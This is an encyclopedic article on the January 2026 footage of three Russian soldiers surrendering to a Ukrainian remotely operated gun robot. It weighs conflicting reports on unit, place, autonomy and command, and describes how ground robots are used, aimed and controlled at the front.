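# Russian soldiers surrendering to an armed Ukrainian ground robot, January 2026

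## Ground robots at the front and what surrender means

On 27 January 2026, the Ukrainian arms company DevDroid released footage of three Russian soldiers surrendering to a Droid TW-7.62, a small, remotely operated vehicle with a machine gun on top. *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers*, Litnarovych's report for the state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, placed the capture near Lyman in eastern Ukraine and credited it to the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade, citing unnamed sources.

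The Droid is a ground robot, an uncrewed vehicle that drives on land. Western writers usually call such a machine a UGV, short for uncrewed (or unmanned) ground vehicle, and Ukrainians call it an NRK, from their words for "ground robotic complex". Ukrainian units completed 7,511 missions with ground robots that January, about 240 a day, according to defence ministry figures reported by Farrell (2026) in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*. Hardly any of those missions can have involved prisoners. The robots mostly carried food, water and ammunition forward and wounded soldiers back, because people could no longer do this work without unacceptable losses.

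### How drones emptied the roads

An FPV drone is a small flying drone that its pilot steers using live video from its camera. It usually carries an explosive and is cheap enough to use against a single car. Both armies fly so many of them that the front now runs through a "kill zone", a strip of land where a drone crew is likely to see and hit anything that moves.

Ukrainian sources put the strip's depth at 500 metres to two kilometres in 2024 and at ten kilometres or more by summer 2025, according to *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025), a paper by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group. One soldier quoted in the paper said that a vehicle within five kilometres of the front was as "good as finished". Another said that it was "virtually suicidal" to bring up supplies by car and that Ukrainian troops were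 walking up to 14 kilometres to deliver them.

Much of the change came from Russian drones that trail an optical fibre and receive their commands through it. Jamming, which drowns out the radio link between pilot and drone, had given vehicles some protection, but these drones have no radio link to jam. Their range was about seven kilometres in early spring 2025 and about 20 by that summer. Forests no longer gave shelter either, because trees weaken a radio signal but interfere much less with a fibre, although it sometimes snags. In the Serebryanske Forest, in the Lyman and Siversk sectors, Russian crews were soon hitting trucks on tracks that Ukrainian drivers had thought fairly safe. Some crews landed a drone beside a road, left it almost switched off for up to several weeks, and reactivated it when a target came past.

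The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* reports that Russia stepped up its strikes on supply routes in January 2026, the month of the surrender, chiefly after its developers began putting Starlink satellite terminals on drones in large numbers. Early that year, the analysis site Re: Russia described a "dead zone" up to 20 kilometres wide in place of a front line. In June, the Institute's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* put the danger at 15 to 25 kilometres from the line. Brigadier General Yevhen Lasiichuk, who commands a Ukrainian airborne corps, gave 20 to 25 kilometres on each side and expected 30 by the end of 2026, according to an interview summarised in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s eastern kill zone is 25 km deep* (2026). Re: Russia's figure is a total width and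 Lasiichuk's is a depth on each side, but even the lowest estimate is far beyond what anyone described in 2024.

Getting in and out was the hard part for soldiers inside the zone. According to Grey Dynamics' *Ukraine 2026*, Russian and Ukrainian units that could not rotate stayed deployed for up to six months, and medical evacuation suffered too. Massed attacks also became rare. Russian infantry now mostly advances on foot in groups of two or three, so a defender is unlikely to meet more than about three men at one spot.

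### What the robots do

Ukrainian forces began trying out wheeled and tracked robots for supply and evacuation after late 2023, when drones first made it very dangerous to drive near the front. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* (2026) explains that a ground robot is harder to jam than a flying drone and much harder to spot than a truck. Most are between a supermarket trolley and a golf cart in size, according to Hambling's *The Advance of Robots on the Ukrainian Front* (2026). They also carry no driver who could be killed if a Russian drone finds them.

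Ground robots also carry more than people can. The 3rd Assault Brigade, which Litnarovych named as the unit in the January capture, reportedly moved more than 200 tonnes by robot in a single month. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calculated that carrying this would have taken 10,000 soldiers with 20 kilograms each. A colonel quoted in the same article said that robots handled 70% of the brigade's front-line logistics. Other reported shares are higher. A BBC report cited by the Atlantic Council put the share at up to 90% of supplies around Pokrovsk in November 2025. *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, gives roughly 80% of front-line logistics in general by May 2026. These figures cover different stretches of front and different dates, so they don't establish a trend, but they all indicate that robots had become the normal means of supply in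 the worst places.

Evacuation is a smaller task than supply, but in some ways a more demanding one. The wounded soldier crawls into a steel capsule on the robot, and an operator drives it out. In *Ukraine Becomes World Leader in Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, Kuzio (2026) describes a 35-mile round trip of three and a half hours during which an FPV drone hit the robot without harming the man inside. Another casualty waited three days to be evacuated. Ukraine's National Guard says its units used flying drones and ground robots to deliver almost 6,200 tonnes of cargo and bring out 499 soldiers, some of them dead, according to Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія за допомогою дронів і НРК доставила 6,2 тисячі тонн вантажів* (2026).

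Combat was the last role ground robots took on. Some armed robots carry explosives, which an operator detonates after driving the robot into a bunker or under a bridge. Others carry a gun in a remotely controlled turret. The best-known example is DevDroid's TW 12.7, a larger relative of the January robot. The Ukrainian army says it used a TW 12.7 to hold a position for 45 days in 2025. No soldiers were stationed with the robot. It was serviced and rearmed every 48 hours, but published accounts don't make clear whether it left the position for this. Hambling cautions that outsiders don't know how effective its fire was.

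How far ground robots can replace infantry is disputed. Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, argues that units which use them well could need up to 30% fewer infantry at the front by the end of 2026, and perhaps 80% fewer eventually. The Atlantic Council points out that robots cannot search and occupy buildings when small Russian groups slip into a town. The machines also fail often. One Ukrainian officer described conditions in which drones and rough ground stopped four out of five from reaching their destination. Axe (2026) reports in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that a Ukrainian force attacked with 28 armed robots and no soldiers in November 2026, and Russian drones defeated them. Biletskyi's 30% looks optimistic on that record, at least for attack. Holding a prepared position is easier, because the robot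 barely has to travel.

Taking prisoners is another infantry job, and it is dangerous even without drones overhead. A soldier has to approach armed men who may be setting a trap and decide in a moment whether to shoot. Hambling counts it among the tasks that suit a robot because whoever makes that decision is no longer the one at risk.

### The size of the fleet

According to Hambling, Ukraine produced only hundreds of ground robots in 2024. In March 2025 the head of the defence ministry's procurement department said the country would send 15,000 to the front, and the ministry later reported that it had beaten all its supply targets for the year. As of January, the plan for 2026 was more than 20,000. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has since set a target of at least 50,000, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Are Becoming Battlefield Platforms*. That target is for robots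 under contract, however, and any contracted in December would not reach the battlefield that year.

Targets are easy to announce, so it helps that there is a figure in money to set beside them. The KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026), from the research arm of the Kyiv School of Economics, values Ukraine's output of ground robots in 2025 at $252 million. That was nearly six times the output of 2024, as UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Defense Tech Market Hits $6.8B* relates, which implies a little over $40 million for the earlier year. Divide $252 million by 15,000 and the average robot comes out at about $17,000. Hambling gives prices from $5,000 to some tens of thousands of dollars, with $26,000 to $29,000 for the DevDroid model, so 15,000 machines is at least a believable number. (It is a rough check. The KSE study itself suggests that the official figures understate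 the market.)

Kuzio writes that 40 Ukrainian companies build 99% of the robots and have 200 models between them. These figures also appear in Hambling's article and many other places, but they all come from a single June 2025 report in *The Economist*, and the number of models has probably changed a good deal since. The 99% figure refers to finished robots, not their parts. Chinese parts remain common in Ukrainian drones generally, although the share of drones that rely on them fell from nearly all in the first year of the war to around 38% by 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*.

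The best evidence of growth is the defence ministry's monthly count of missions, which Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026) gives in full:

| Month of 2026 | Supply and evacuation missions |
|---|---|
| January | 7,511 |
| February | 7,960 |
| March | 9,072 |
| April | 11,028 |
| May | 14,059 |
| June | 16,663 |
| July | 19,935 |
| August | 25,136 |
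| September | 28,491 |
| October | 31,398 |

The count more than quadrupled in nine months. Units log each successful mission in Delta, the army's battlefield software, and staff of Brave1, a government-backed body for defence technology, check the entries. Units earn points for each verified mission, which they can spend on equipment. This gives them a good reason to report every success, so some of the rise may come from fuller reporting. The count leaves out missions in which the robot never arrived. Ukrinform describes it as covering only supply and evacuation, so it would also exclude an armed mission like the one near Lyman.

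Even so, ground robots were a small part of the drone war when the three Russians surrendered. In December 2025 Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, the military's drone branch, flew more than 339,000 missions and carried out 2,100 with ground robots, according to its commander's figures in Kyiv Post's *Ukraine’s Drones Killing Russian Troops Faster Than Kremlin Can Recruit New Ones*. That is about 160 flights for every ground mission.

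Russia also supplies its troops by ground robot. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 of these robots in 2026. Vivdych (2026) noted in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* that this exceeds the Ukrainian General Staff's own total of 3,213 since 2022. Perhaps the first figure counts hits and the second counts machines destroyed.

### Remote control and autonomy

Several early reports called the January robot autonomous. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* describes the men surrendering to "an autonomous combat machine". But DevDroid said the mission "was completed remotely", and the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua wrote in *Ukrainian NRK Droid TW-7.62 captured three Russians at once* that the robot's operator had captured the soldiers.

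A remotely operated weapon is one that a person steers and fires over a communications link. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The two can be confused because a single machine may have both remotely operated and autonomous functions. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes how Ukrainian companies sell autonomy in separate modules, small chips with software and sometimes a camera, that a builder can add to an FPV drone or a ground robot's turret. One module might navigate and another recognise targets. A turret can therefore automatically find a person in the camera picture and keep the gun trained on him as he moves, while the operator decides whether to fire.

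The TW-7.62 seems to be a machine of this mixed kind. Litnarovych calls it remotely operated and also lists automatic target detection, acquisition and tracking among its features. The same list appears almost word for word in dev.ua and in Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Droid TW 7.62 UGV Helps Repel Russian Assault*, so it is best treated as one description by the manufacturer rather than three separate observations. An official quoted by Small Wars Journal in May 2026 said that Ukrainians were against letting the robots fire by themselves because civilians, including children and old people, still live where the army is fighting.

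### Surrender, captivity and exchange

A soldier surrenders by ceasing to fight and making clear to the enemy that he is giving himself up. He is then *hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight". The term also covers soldiers who have been captured or are too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves. The law of war, the treaties and customary rules on conduct in armed conflict, forbids attacking anyone who is *hors de combat*. A prisoner of war is a combatant who has fallen into the enemy's power, and the Third Geneva Convention of 1949 sets out how his captors must treat him.

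When soldiers surrender to infantry, they become captives within seconds because someone is there to take their rifles. With a robot, there can be a delay between surrender and captivity. The men may have given up in full view of a camera while the nearest person able to search them is kilometres away, across ground under Russian drone surveillance.

DevDroid's announcement of the capture said, "The exchange fund has been replenished." The exchange fund is the Ukrainian term for Russian prisoners whom Ukraine holds to trade for its own. The phrase was already routine. Three weeks earlier, Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian soldiers evacuate Russian POW using ground robot* (2026) reported that Ukraine's security service had used a TW 12.7 to carry a captured Russian away from the front, also to add to the exchange fund. Soldiers had captured him, and the robot only transported him. Because a Russian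 taken alive may be traded for a Ukrainian prisoner, the operator of an armed robot has a practical as well as a legal reason to hold fire when a soldier surrenders.

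## What the January 2026 footage shows and what is known about it

On the morning of 27 January, a video of three men surrendering to a ground robot spread quickly on social media. dev.ua wrote that the robot "turned out to be" a Droid TW-7.62 made by DevDroid, so people may have been sharing the video before they knew who made the robot. The site doesn't say who first posted the video.

DevDroid released the footage that day with a statement of six short sentences. The company wrote that there had been no risk to Ukrainian fighters, that the mission "was completed remotely" and that the exchange fund had grown. The rest was a slogan about modern warfare, with robots at the front and people safe. The statement, as quoted by news outlets, includes no date, place or unit, and no account of how the men came to surrender.

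The next day Tymofiy Mylovanov, president of the Kyiv School of Economics, shared the video in an English post on X. He credited Militarnyi and added "Zero Ukrainian casualties". *Russian Soldiers Seen Surrendering to Gun-Wielding Robot* (Tangermann, 2026) was based on that post, and The Week's *Ukrainian robot Droid TW-7.62 capturing Russian soldiers in battle fields* also took its picture from X. Much of the coverage therefore relies on the same short video and the same six sentences, so agreement between two articles is weak evidence that either is right.

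### The scene in the yard

Censor.NET's *"It's just fantastic": Ukrainian combat robot captures three occupiers* describes the footage in the most detail. The robot's camera films the yard of a rural house. Three men come out of the building one after another with their hands up. One takes off his body armour in front of the camera, and all three end up lying in the snow.

Euromaidan Press' *For first time in history, Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* gives nearly the same order of events. All three men approach the robot one by one, remove their gear and lie down next to it, whereas Censor.NET mentions one man taking off a vest. Business Insider's *A Ukrainian arms maker was surprised to see Russian soldiers surrender* (2026) describes only the raised arms and the lying down. At least one man seems to have taken off his body armour. The other two may have done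 the same, or may not have been wearing any.

Tangermann writes that one of the men "appears to be covered in blood", and The Week repeats the detail without the "appears". Censor.NET, Euromaidan Press and Litnarovych don't mention blood. The omission is odd for such a striking detail, but they were presenting the capture as a triumph of technology and may have thought the blood irrelevant.

Tangermann also noticed a separate drone that appeared to be pointed at the soldiers. He doesn't say whether the drone is visible in the footage or filmed some of it. If it was filming, a second Ukrainian crew was probably operating it and could see the yard from above, which the robot's own camera could not show.

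Much else in the reports comes from captions. A camera mounted on a robot shows little of the robot, so viewers mostly depend on DevDroid to identify the model. Censor.NET adds that the men were obeying the operator's commands and waiting for an evacuation team. Both may be true, but footage of three men lying in the snow doesn't confirm either. Censor.NET also writes that the man who took off his vest was showing that he had no weapons. This goes too far, because he could still have had a grenade in his pocket. DevDroid's research director later mentioned grenades when he explained why a robot suits this job.

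Olumba (2026), an Aston University academic, wrote in an article republished by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ that the impact of facing a robot was "written on the faces" of the men. They had presumably endured a lot before the robot arrived, and one seems to have been bleeding, so their faces are poor evidence of how the robot affected them.

### Unit, place and date

Several writers besides Litnarovych name the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade, the Lyman direction or both, but it isn't clear that any of them checked these details. Militarnyi's *UGV Eliminates Russian Infantry During Ambush Near Pokrovsk* names the brigade but gives no location for the surrender. Another Militarnyi article mentions the capture without naming the brigade or the location. The Lowy Institute puts the surrender near Lyman.

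A later UNITED24 Media article names the same brigade and direction but attributes these details to DevDroid. The company may have confirmed them in the meantime, but it is at least as likely that the writer mixed up the company's statement with information from the outlet's own sources. Litnarovych had kept the two separate.

The Week also names the 3rd Brigade but puts the capture in Kharkiv region. Both locations could be right, because Lyman is in Donetsk region near the border with Kharkiv region, and the "Lyman direction" is a sector of the front that extends well beyond the town.

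Zaporizhzhia is harder to reconcile, since that front is well over a hundred kilometres to the south-west. Olumba places the capture there without giving a source, as does 112.ua's *How a Ukrainian Robot Drone Captured Three Russian Soldiers*, an undated summary of a report by the Ukrainian broadcaster TSN. In the summary, military technology expert Volodymyr Rusetskyi identifies the robot as a Droid 12.7, the larger model. DevDroid, the manufacturer, calls it a TW-7.62 and is presumably right. If TSN misidentified the robot, it may also have misreported the front.

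TSN may also have been describing a different capture, because DevDroid says Russians have surrendered to its robots on other occasions. But Olumba clearly means the January footage, since he mentions the month, the three soldiers and the video that circulated online.

| Account | Unit | Place | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litnarovych | 3rd Separate Assault Brigade | Lyman direction | The outlet's unnamed sources |
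| UNITED24 Media, later article | 3rd Separate Assault Brigade | Lyman direction | DevDroid |
| Militarnyi, on the Pokrovsk ambush | 3rd Separate Assault Brigade | Not given | None |
| The Week | 3rd Separate Assault Brigade | Kharkiv region | None |
| 112.ua | Not given | Zaporizhzhia front | TSN report |
| Olumba | Not given | Zaporizhzhia | None |

Geolocation could establish where the January footage was filmed by matching buildings, trees and roads in the video to satellite images, but no geolocation has come to light. A rural yard under snow, filmed from a low robot, would show few features to match, although a drone's view from above would help.

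No statement by the 3rd Brigade about the capture has surfaced either, though the brigade is usually open about its use of robots. That same January, according to the Lowy Institute, it released footage of a ground robot carrying 12 anti-tank mines into an attack on Russian troops in a building. It had also taken prisoners with a ground robot in the summer of 2025, as dev.ua noted in its report on the Droid. This history makes the brigade a plausible candidate, but also the first one a journalist would think of, so a mistaken attribution would be easy to make and hard to notice.

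Lyman and the 3rd Brigade remain the best-supported location and unit, because Litnarovych at least claims to have had sources. But this identification rests on a single outlet, which the Ukrainian state backs.

The day of the capture is also uncertain. Militarnyi gives 27 January, but may simply be using the date the video was released. *Ukraine Military Situation Report* (Kasapoğlu, 2026), written for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, and dated 28 January, places the capture "last week". The 28th was a Wednesday, so taken literally this means 25 January or earlier. But Kasapoğlu uses the same phrase for all the fighting in the report and may mean the previous seven days. A unit would have good reason to delay releasing such a video at least until its soldiers and prisoners had left the area. A capture some days before the 27th therefore seems a little more likely than one on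 the day itself.

### Commands and the loudspeaker

Several reports say the men acted on orders. Censor.NET writes that the orders came from the robot's operator. Euromaidan Press first describes the men as "following all commands" and later as following "the robot's commands". Charter 97's *Ukrainian Robots Take Russians Captive On Their Own* (2026) retells the Business Insider article from a translation by the news agency UNIAN. It says the men lay down on command, but the Business Insider article mentions no command. None of these reports explains how an order would have reached the yard.

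No known report of the January capture mentions a loudspeaker, and the published descriptions of the video don't mention an audible voice from the robot or from a drone overhead.

The idea may come from reports of other captures. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that in July 2025 a ground robot of the 3rd Brigade broadcast a demand to surrender or die, and that seventeen Russians came out with their hands up. dev.ua covered a more recent case in which soldiers of the Hart border brigade used a loudspeaker attached to a Matrice reconnaissance drone to direct Russian attackers into captivity. The dev.ua article brings up the Droid video right after this case. It doesn't mention a loudspeaker on the Droid, but a hurried reader could easily assume there was one.

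The three men leave the house in turn and then all lie down, which looks as if they are following instructions. Those instructions could have reached them in other ways. Business Insider notes that Ukrainian drones have dropped written instructions for surrender, and that Ukraine published a video in 2022 explaining to Russian soldiers how to surrender to a drone. The men may also have worked out what to do for themselves, since putting their hands up and then lying flat is a fairly obvious response to having a machine gun pointed at them.

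### "Autonomous" and "completed remotely"

DevDroid's word "remotely" is hard to reconcile with a robot that acted on its own, and reports that suggest it was autonomous tend to contradict themselves. Litnarovych mentions autonomous systems in his opening sentence but calls the Droid remotely operated in the next paragraph. Euromaidan Press calls the robot an "autonomous combat machine" but, by the end of the article, describes it as "operating under remote supervision".

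The Week makes the strongest claim about the robot's autonomy, writing that its ballistic computer can "detect, track and engage targets autonomously". Soon afterwards, the same article lists the autonomous functions as detection, acquisition and tracking, which matches DevDroid's own list. Engaging targets autonomously would make the Droid an autonomous weapon. DevDroid is not known to have claimed this capability for the TW-7.62, and The Week gives no source for it. The word "engage" looks like a slip in paraphrasing the company's description.

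The reports describe no Ukrainian soldier in the video, but that does not show who controlled the robot's gun, since an operator several kilometres away would not be visible either. The absence of infantry probably explains the confusion about whether the robot was autonomous. Censor.NET writes that the robot captured the men "single-handedly", and Euromaidan Press puts "autonomous" and "without infantry engagement" in the same sentence, as if one followed from the other.

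Olumba writes that Ukraine currently operates its ground robots remotely, with limited automated functions. His view carries some weight because he argues for stricter international rules on autonomous weapons and has no motive to play down their spread. The Lowy Institute also calls the January robot "remotely piloted".

The Droid's software can keep its gun trained on a person. Nobody has said whether the operator was using that function while the men crossed the yard.

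### What DevDroid's research director said later

In a May 2026 Business Insider article, Oleg Fedoryshyn, DevDroid's director of research and development, said he was "a little bit surprised" by reports that Russian soldiers had surrendered to one of the company's robots. Ukrainian units don't share full operational details with manufacturers, but he suspected that soldiers had been nearby and that flying drones had supported the mission.

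Fedoryshyn was guessing, and said so. His comment is still among the more useful ones on the operation because it goes against his company's interest. DevDroid sells robots that replace infantry, and its January statement gave the impression that no infantry had been needed. The drone that Tangermann noticed is consistent with Fedoryshyn's guess about air support.

Fedoryshyn's remarks also bear on how reliable the January statement is. DevDroid can vouch for its own robot, and it presumably got the footage from the unit or from someone close to it. But if the company never had the full details, it could not vouch for the claim that the mission involved no risk to Ukrainian fighters. The robot would have spared them only the first approach. If a surrendering man sets off a grenade beside a robot, Fedoryshyn said, the explosion will just "destroy some metal, and that's all". Soldiers close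 enough to collect three prisoners would still have been within reach of Russian drones.

UNITED24 Media's wording changed in the same direction. In January, Litnarovych described a mission "conducted entirely without risking Ukrainian personnel". The outlet's later article claims only that the mission did not expose them to direct fire, which could be true even if a squad was waiting behind the next treeline. Fedoryshyn did not say how near he thought the Ukrainian soldiers were.

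### Before and after the video

The published descriptions all begin with the men coming out of the house or walking with their arms raised, so they don't cover what persuaded the men to leave. Mylovanov wrote that Ukraine "forced" them to surrender, and UNITED24 Media later used the same word, but neither explained how.

The capture of July 2025 shows that a video of a surrender can leave out the attack that led to it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Ukrainian pilots sent an FPV drone into the Russian trench and a ground robot launched a rocket before the seventeen men came out. A clip of the last minute would have looked about as calm as the January footage. A similar attack on the house may have preceded the January surrender, or the three men may have been cut off, exhausted and glad of a chance to surrender. Business Insider mentions poor morale and minimal training among the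 usual reasons for Russian surrenders.

A drone, a shell or the Droid's machine gun may have wounded the man. He may also have been hurt days earlier, or the blood may be someone else's. The reports don't say whether the robot fired before the men came out. The video starts with their hands already raised, so it doesn't show how long they had been trying to surrender. The reports also don't give the length of the original recording or say whether anyone cut it.

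The descriptions end with the three men on the ground. The only direct evidence of what happened next is DevDroid's sentence about the exchange fund, which implies that Ukrainian soldiers collected the men alive and that Ukraine holds, or held, them as prisoners. UNITED24 Media's later article cites the capture as an example of drone operators guiding surrendering men towards Ukrainian lines until troops could take them into custody, which would mean the three got up and walked. Censor.NET instead says they waited in the snow for a team to fetch them. No known report names the men or says who searched them, whether the bloodied man received treatment, or whether Ukraine has since exchanged any of them.

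## How the Droid TW-7.62 is driven, aimed and fired

Two Ukrainian companies make the Droid TW-7.62. NUMO Robotics builds the vehicle, an electric tracked platform that shares the company's name. DevDroid adds the armed turret and the software that helps aim it. Without the turret, the platform can carry supplies or wounded soldiers, and buyers can fit it with a tipping body, barbed wire or flails for clearing mines.

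NUMO Robotics gives the platform's dimensions as 1.5 by 1.23 by 1.4 metres. It weighs 320 kilograms empty and up to 620 loaded, and has a range of 25 kilometres on its standard batteries or 45 on larger ones. The company now gives a top speed of 10 km/h, but the robot in the January footage was probably slower, because customers received the faster version only from April 2026, according to dev.ua's *NUMO Robotics has updated the basic configuration of its flagship NUMO NRC*. UNITED24 Media listed the earlier platform's top speed as 7 km/h, so a man could outrun it.

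That gun is a KT-7.62, the Ukrainian version of the PKT, a 7.62 mm Soviet tank machine gun. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Droid TW* describes a family of robots that first carried the 12.7 mm Browning and later gained the smaller weapon. The ministry says they carry 480 to 1,000 rounds, depending on the version, and can hit people or vehicles up to a kilometre away. A crew can bring one forward in a pickup truck and have it ready in five minutes. The smaller gun is used partly because 12.7 mm weapons are scarce, while soldiers can often salvage PKTs from damaged armoured vehicles, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Robots taking the place of soldiers* (2026).

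No price for the TW-7.62 has come to light. The $26,000 to $29,000 that Hambling mentions is DevDroid's price for the larger TW-12.7, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun*. DevDroid's chief executive, Yurii Poritskyi, said in NV's *How Ukrainian ground robots fight, deliver weapons, and save lives* that a fully equipped Ukrainian supply robot, with satellite link and large batteries, costs up to about $20,000. The vehicle and its communications therefore seem to account for most of an armed robot's cost.

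### From the camera to the trigger

The operator sees through three cameras, which Poritskyi described in Militarnyi's *Ukrainian DevDroid Deploys AI-Driven Target Detection for UGV Platforms*. A daytime camera can pick out people at up to 1,000 metres, and a wide-angle camera shows the ground in front of the robot. A thermal camera, which detects heat, finds people at 600 to 700 metres, depending on the weather. The defence ministry gives longer ranges, 1.5 kilometres by day and one kilometre by night, but the difference hardly matters in the yard of a house.

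A communications link carries the pictures to the operator and the commands back to the robot. The basic NUMO uses Wi-Fi with a range of up to 1.5 kilometres, and buyers can add a Starlink satellite terminal or a connection to the mobile phone network. Spetstechnoexport, Ukraine's state arms exporter, gives a range of five kilometres between the heavier robot and its control station in *Droid TW-12.7*. Pultarova (2025), in *SpaceX Starlink internet isn't fast enough for Ukraine's combat robots*, describes a tethered relay drone that hovers 150 metres up and extends a ground radio's range from a couple of kilometres to more than 40. Poritskyi said that with Starlink the operator can be at any distance. DevDroid hasn't said which link the January robot used.

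The operator watches the pictures on a screen and drives with a tablet or a gamepad. He aims by turning the turret with electric motors. A ballistic computer then works out where the barrel should point, given the distance, the type of ammunition, the wind and the target's speed across the view. This helps at several hundred metres, where a bullet drops noticeably and a walking man has time to move before it arrives, but it makes almost no difference at the distance of the three men lying beside the robot.

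Firing takes one more command, which works an electric trigger on the gun. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine war fuels rise of killer AI robots* describes this step on the Wolly, a DevDroid turret, during its development. The software drew a box around each target it identified, and the operator pulled the trigger on a PlayStation controller to open fire.

### What the AI does

DevDroid's software has one mode that alerts the operator when anything in the picture moves and another that does so when it detects a person. The company trained the software on a large amount of combat footage. Mykola Zinkevych (callsign Makar), who commands the 3rd Assault Brigade's NC13 robot company, told Ukrainska Pravda that an operator can set a sector for the turret to sweep by itself. When the turret detects movement or heat, it starts tracking and sends an alert. One person can watch three or four sectors this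 way, and Poritskyi says the operator does not need to look at the screen continuously.

The defence ministry went further in April 2025, when it announced that the robot's AI could recognise "enemy personnel" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukraine's Defence Ministry unveils AI-powered Droid TW combat robot*). That claim is probably too strong, because Vadym, a DevDroid employee, has warned that AI may confuse a Ukrainian soldier with a Russian one if their uniforms are similar, according to The Public's *Artificial intelligence is already on the front lines*. The software finds people, and the operator has to work out whose side they are on. DevDroid has not claimed that the software recognises surrender.

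Published descriptions disagree about whether the robot can fire without an operator. Khomenko, in *Ukraine’s Machine-Gun Robot Takes on Russian Assault*, lists engaging targets among its autonomous functions, as does The Week. Militarnyi, writing about the same battle, lists only target acquisition (locking on to a target) and tracking, as DevDroid usually does. Spetstechnoexport offers the larger model with "manual and AI-assisted automatic targeting", which may or may not include firing without an operator. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *Ukrainian AI Robot Gunner Repels Russian Forces on Eastern Front*, goes furthest, describing the AI system itself as fighting Russian troops.

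Vadym, of DevDroid, said that automatic firing was switched off because of the danger to Ukrainian soldiers. "We can turn it on", he said, but the company first needed more experience and more feedback from the troops. Oleg Prots, a co-founder, saw no technical obstacle to a fully autonomous turret but "a lot of legal conflicts", such as who would answer for friendly fire. In dev.ua's *Ukrainian DevDroid created an AI system for UGV that helps capture targets*, he argued that the operator should fire the final shot.

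On this evidence, the TW-7.62 is remotely operated by choice, which might be easy to reverse. RBC-Ukraine's *NATO impressed by Ukrainian combat robots, praise their key battlefield edge* (2026) reports that DevDroid updates its robots' software remotely, much as a phone company does. A robot that needed an operator's command in January could have different functions a year later without any visible change.

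Some grenade launchers may already be closer to firing by themselves. Zinkevych said that an operator can mark the boundaries of a wood and the turret will "independently engage targets" there in a zigzag pattern. He may have meant only that the software spaces out the shots after a person orders them. If the turret determines when to start firing, it is an autonomous weapon. Nobody has described this function on the TW-7.62.

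### What the operator can see and hear

Driving a robot by camera is difficult. Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine who operated a bomb-disposal robot in Afghanistan, writes for the Modern War Institute at West Point that he once spent nearly forty minutes inching it down a shallow ravine. None of its four cameras showed what the tracks were about to hit, so he stopped every few metres and tried to piece the scene together from the grainy pictures. Better cameras haven't solved this problem. When a Kyiv Post reporter visited a 3rd Assault Brigade control centre in November 2025, a robot got stuck on something that nobody could identify from the screens.

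Pultarova found that a Starlink terminal on a ground robot may get as little as 10 megabits per second because so many terminals share the service near the front. The slow connection degrades the video, and operators have to keep to about 10 km/h. An operator with a poor picture might see that a man has raised his arms but not whether he is holding anything.

The picture also reaches the operator late. DevDroid and NUMO Robotics don't publish the length of the delay, but if it were half a second, a robot moving at 7 km/h would travel about a metre before its operator saw where it was. A man in front of the gun could drop his rifle and still appear armed on the screen for a moment.

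The published specifications list no microphone, so an operator relying only on the robot probably cannot hear the people in front of it. At night he can use the thermal camera, which shows differences in temperature but not colour, so he would see a man clearly but might not see a white flag.

Fog hinders operators more than darkness does. On 10 December 2025, according to NV, it grounded the flying drones, and thermal cameras showed only white haze. The 5th Assault Brigade expected Russian troops to take advantage of the fog and sent a TW-12.7 out along a road. The operator, more than a kilometre away, opened fire when a Russian armoured carrier appeared on the monitor. Poritskyi said the driver was killed and the vehicle hit a tree. The robot was presumably close enough to the road for its cameras to work.

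In clear weather, a flying drone can show much of what the robot's cameras miss, such as what is behind a wall or whether more men are waiting inside a house. In the control centre that Kyiv Post visited, one soldier's main job was to follow more than 25 video feeds from ground robots and flying drones and help her commander make sense of them. The operator who fires the gun may therefore rely on colleagues who can see more than he can. Zinkevych also told Liuksikov (2025), in *The Winner is Not the One Who Invented the Technology*, that it is hard to train a machine gunner and even harder to train one to work remotely through a turret's software.

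### Lost links and lost robots

Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, considers communication the hardest problem with ground robots. In Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware*, he says that a robot without a control signal either stops or "enters an uncontrolled state". Hills, buildings and trees can block the signal. A flying drone has less trouble because it is above most of them.

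Russian forces also jam the robots' links, and Ukrainian units sometimes jam their own robots by accident. Starlink is harder to jam. However, Ukrainian crews report a Russian jammer that can disrupt it over roughly 20 square kilometres, though they have seen only about ten of these devices, according to The Next Web's *Russia tries to jam Starlink to counter Ukraine’s long-range drones*. Operators can keep a second kind of link in reserve or use a fibre-optic cable.

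If the link failed during a surrender, the operator would lose both the video feed and control of the gun. The prisoners might not notice, since a robot without a signal can look much like one that is waiting. A jammed round would also disarm the robot, because someone usually has to clear the gun in person. Engineers have begun to fit some Ukrainian robots with remote reloading systems for this reason.

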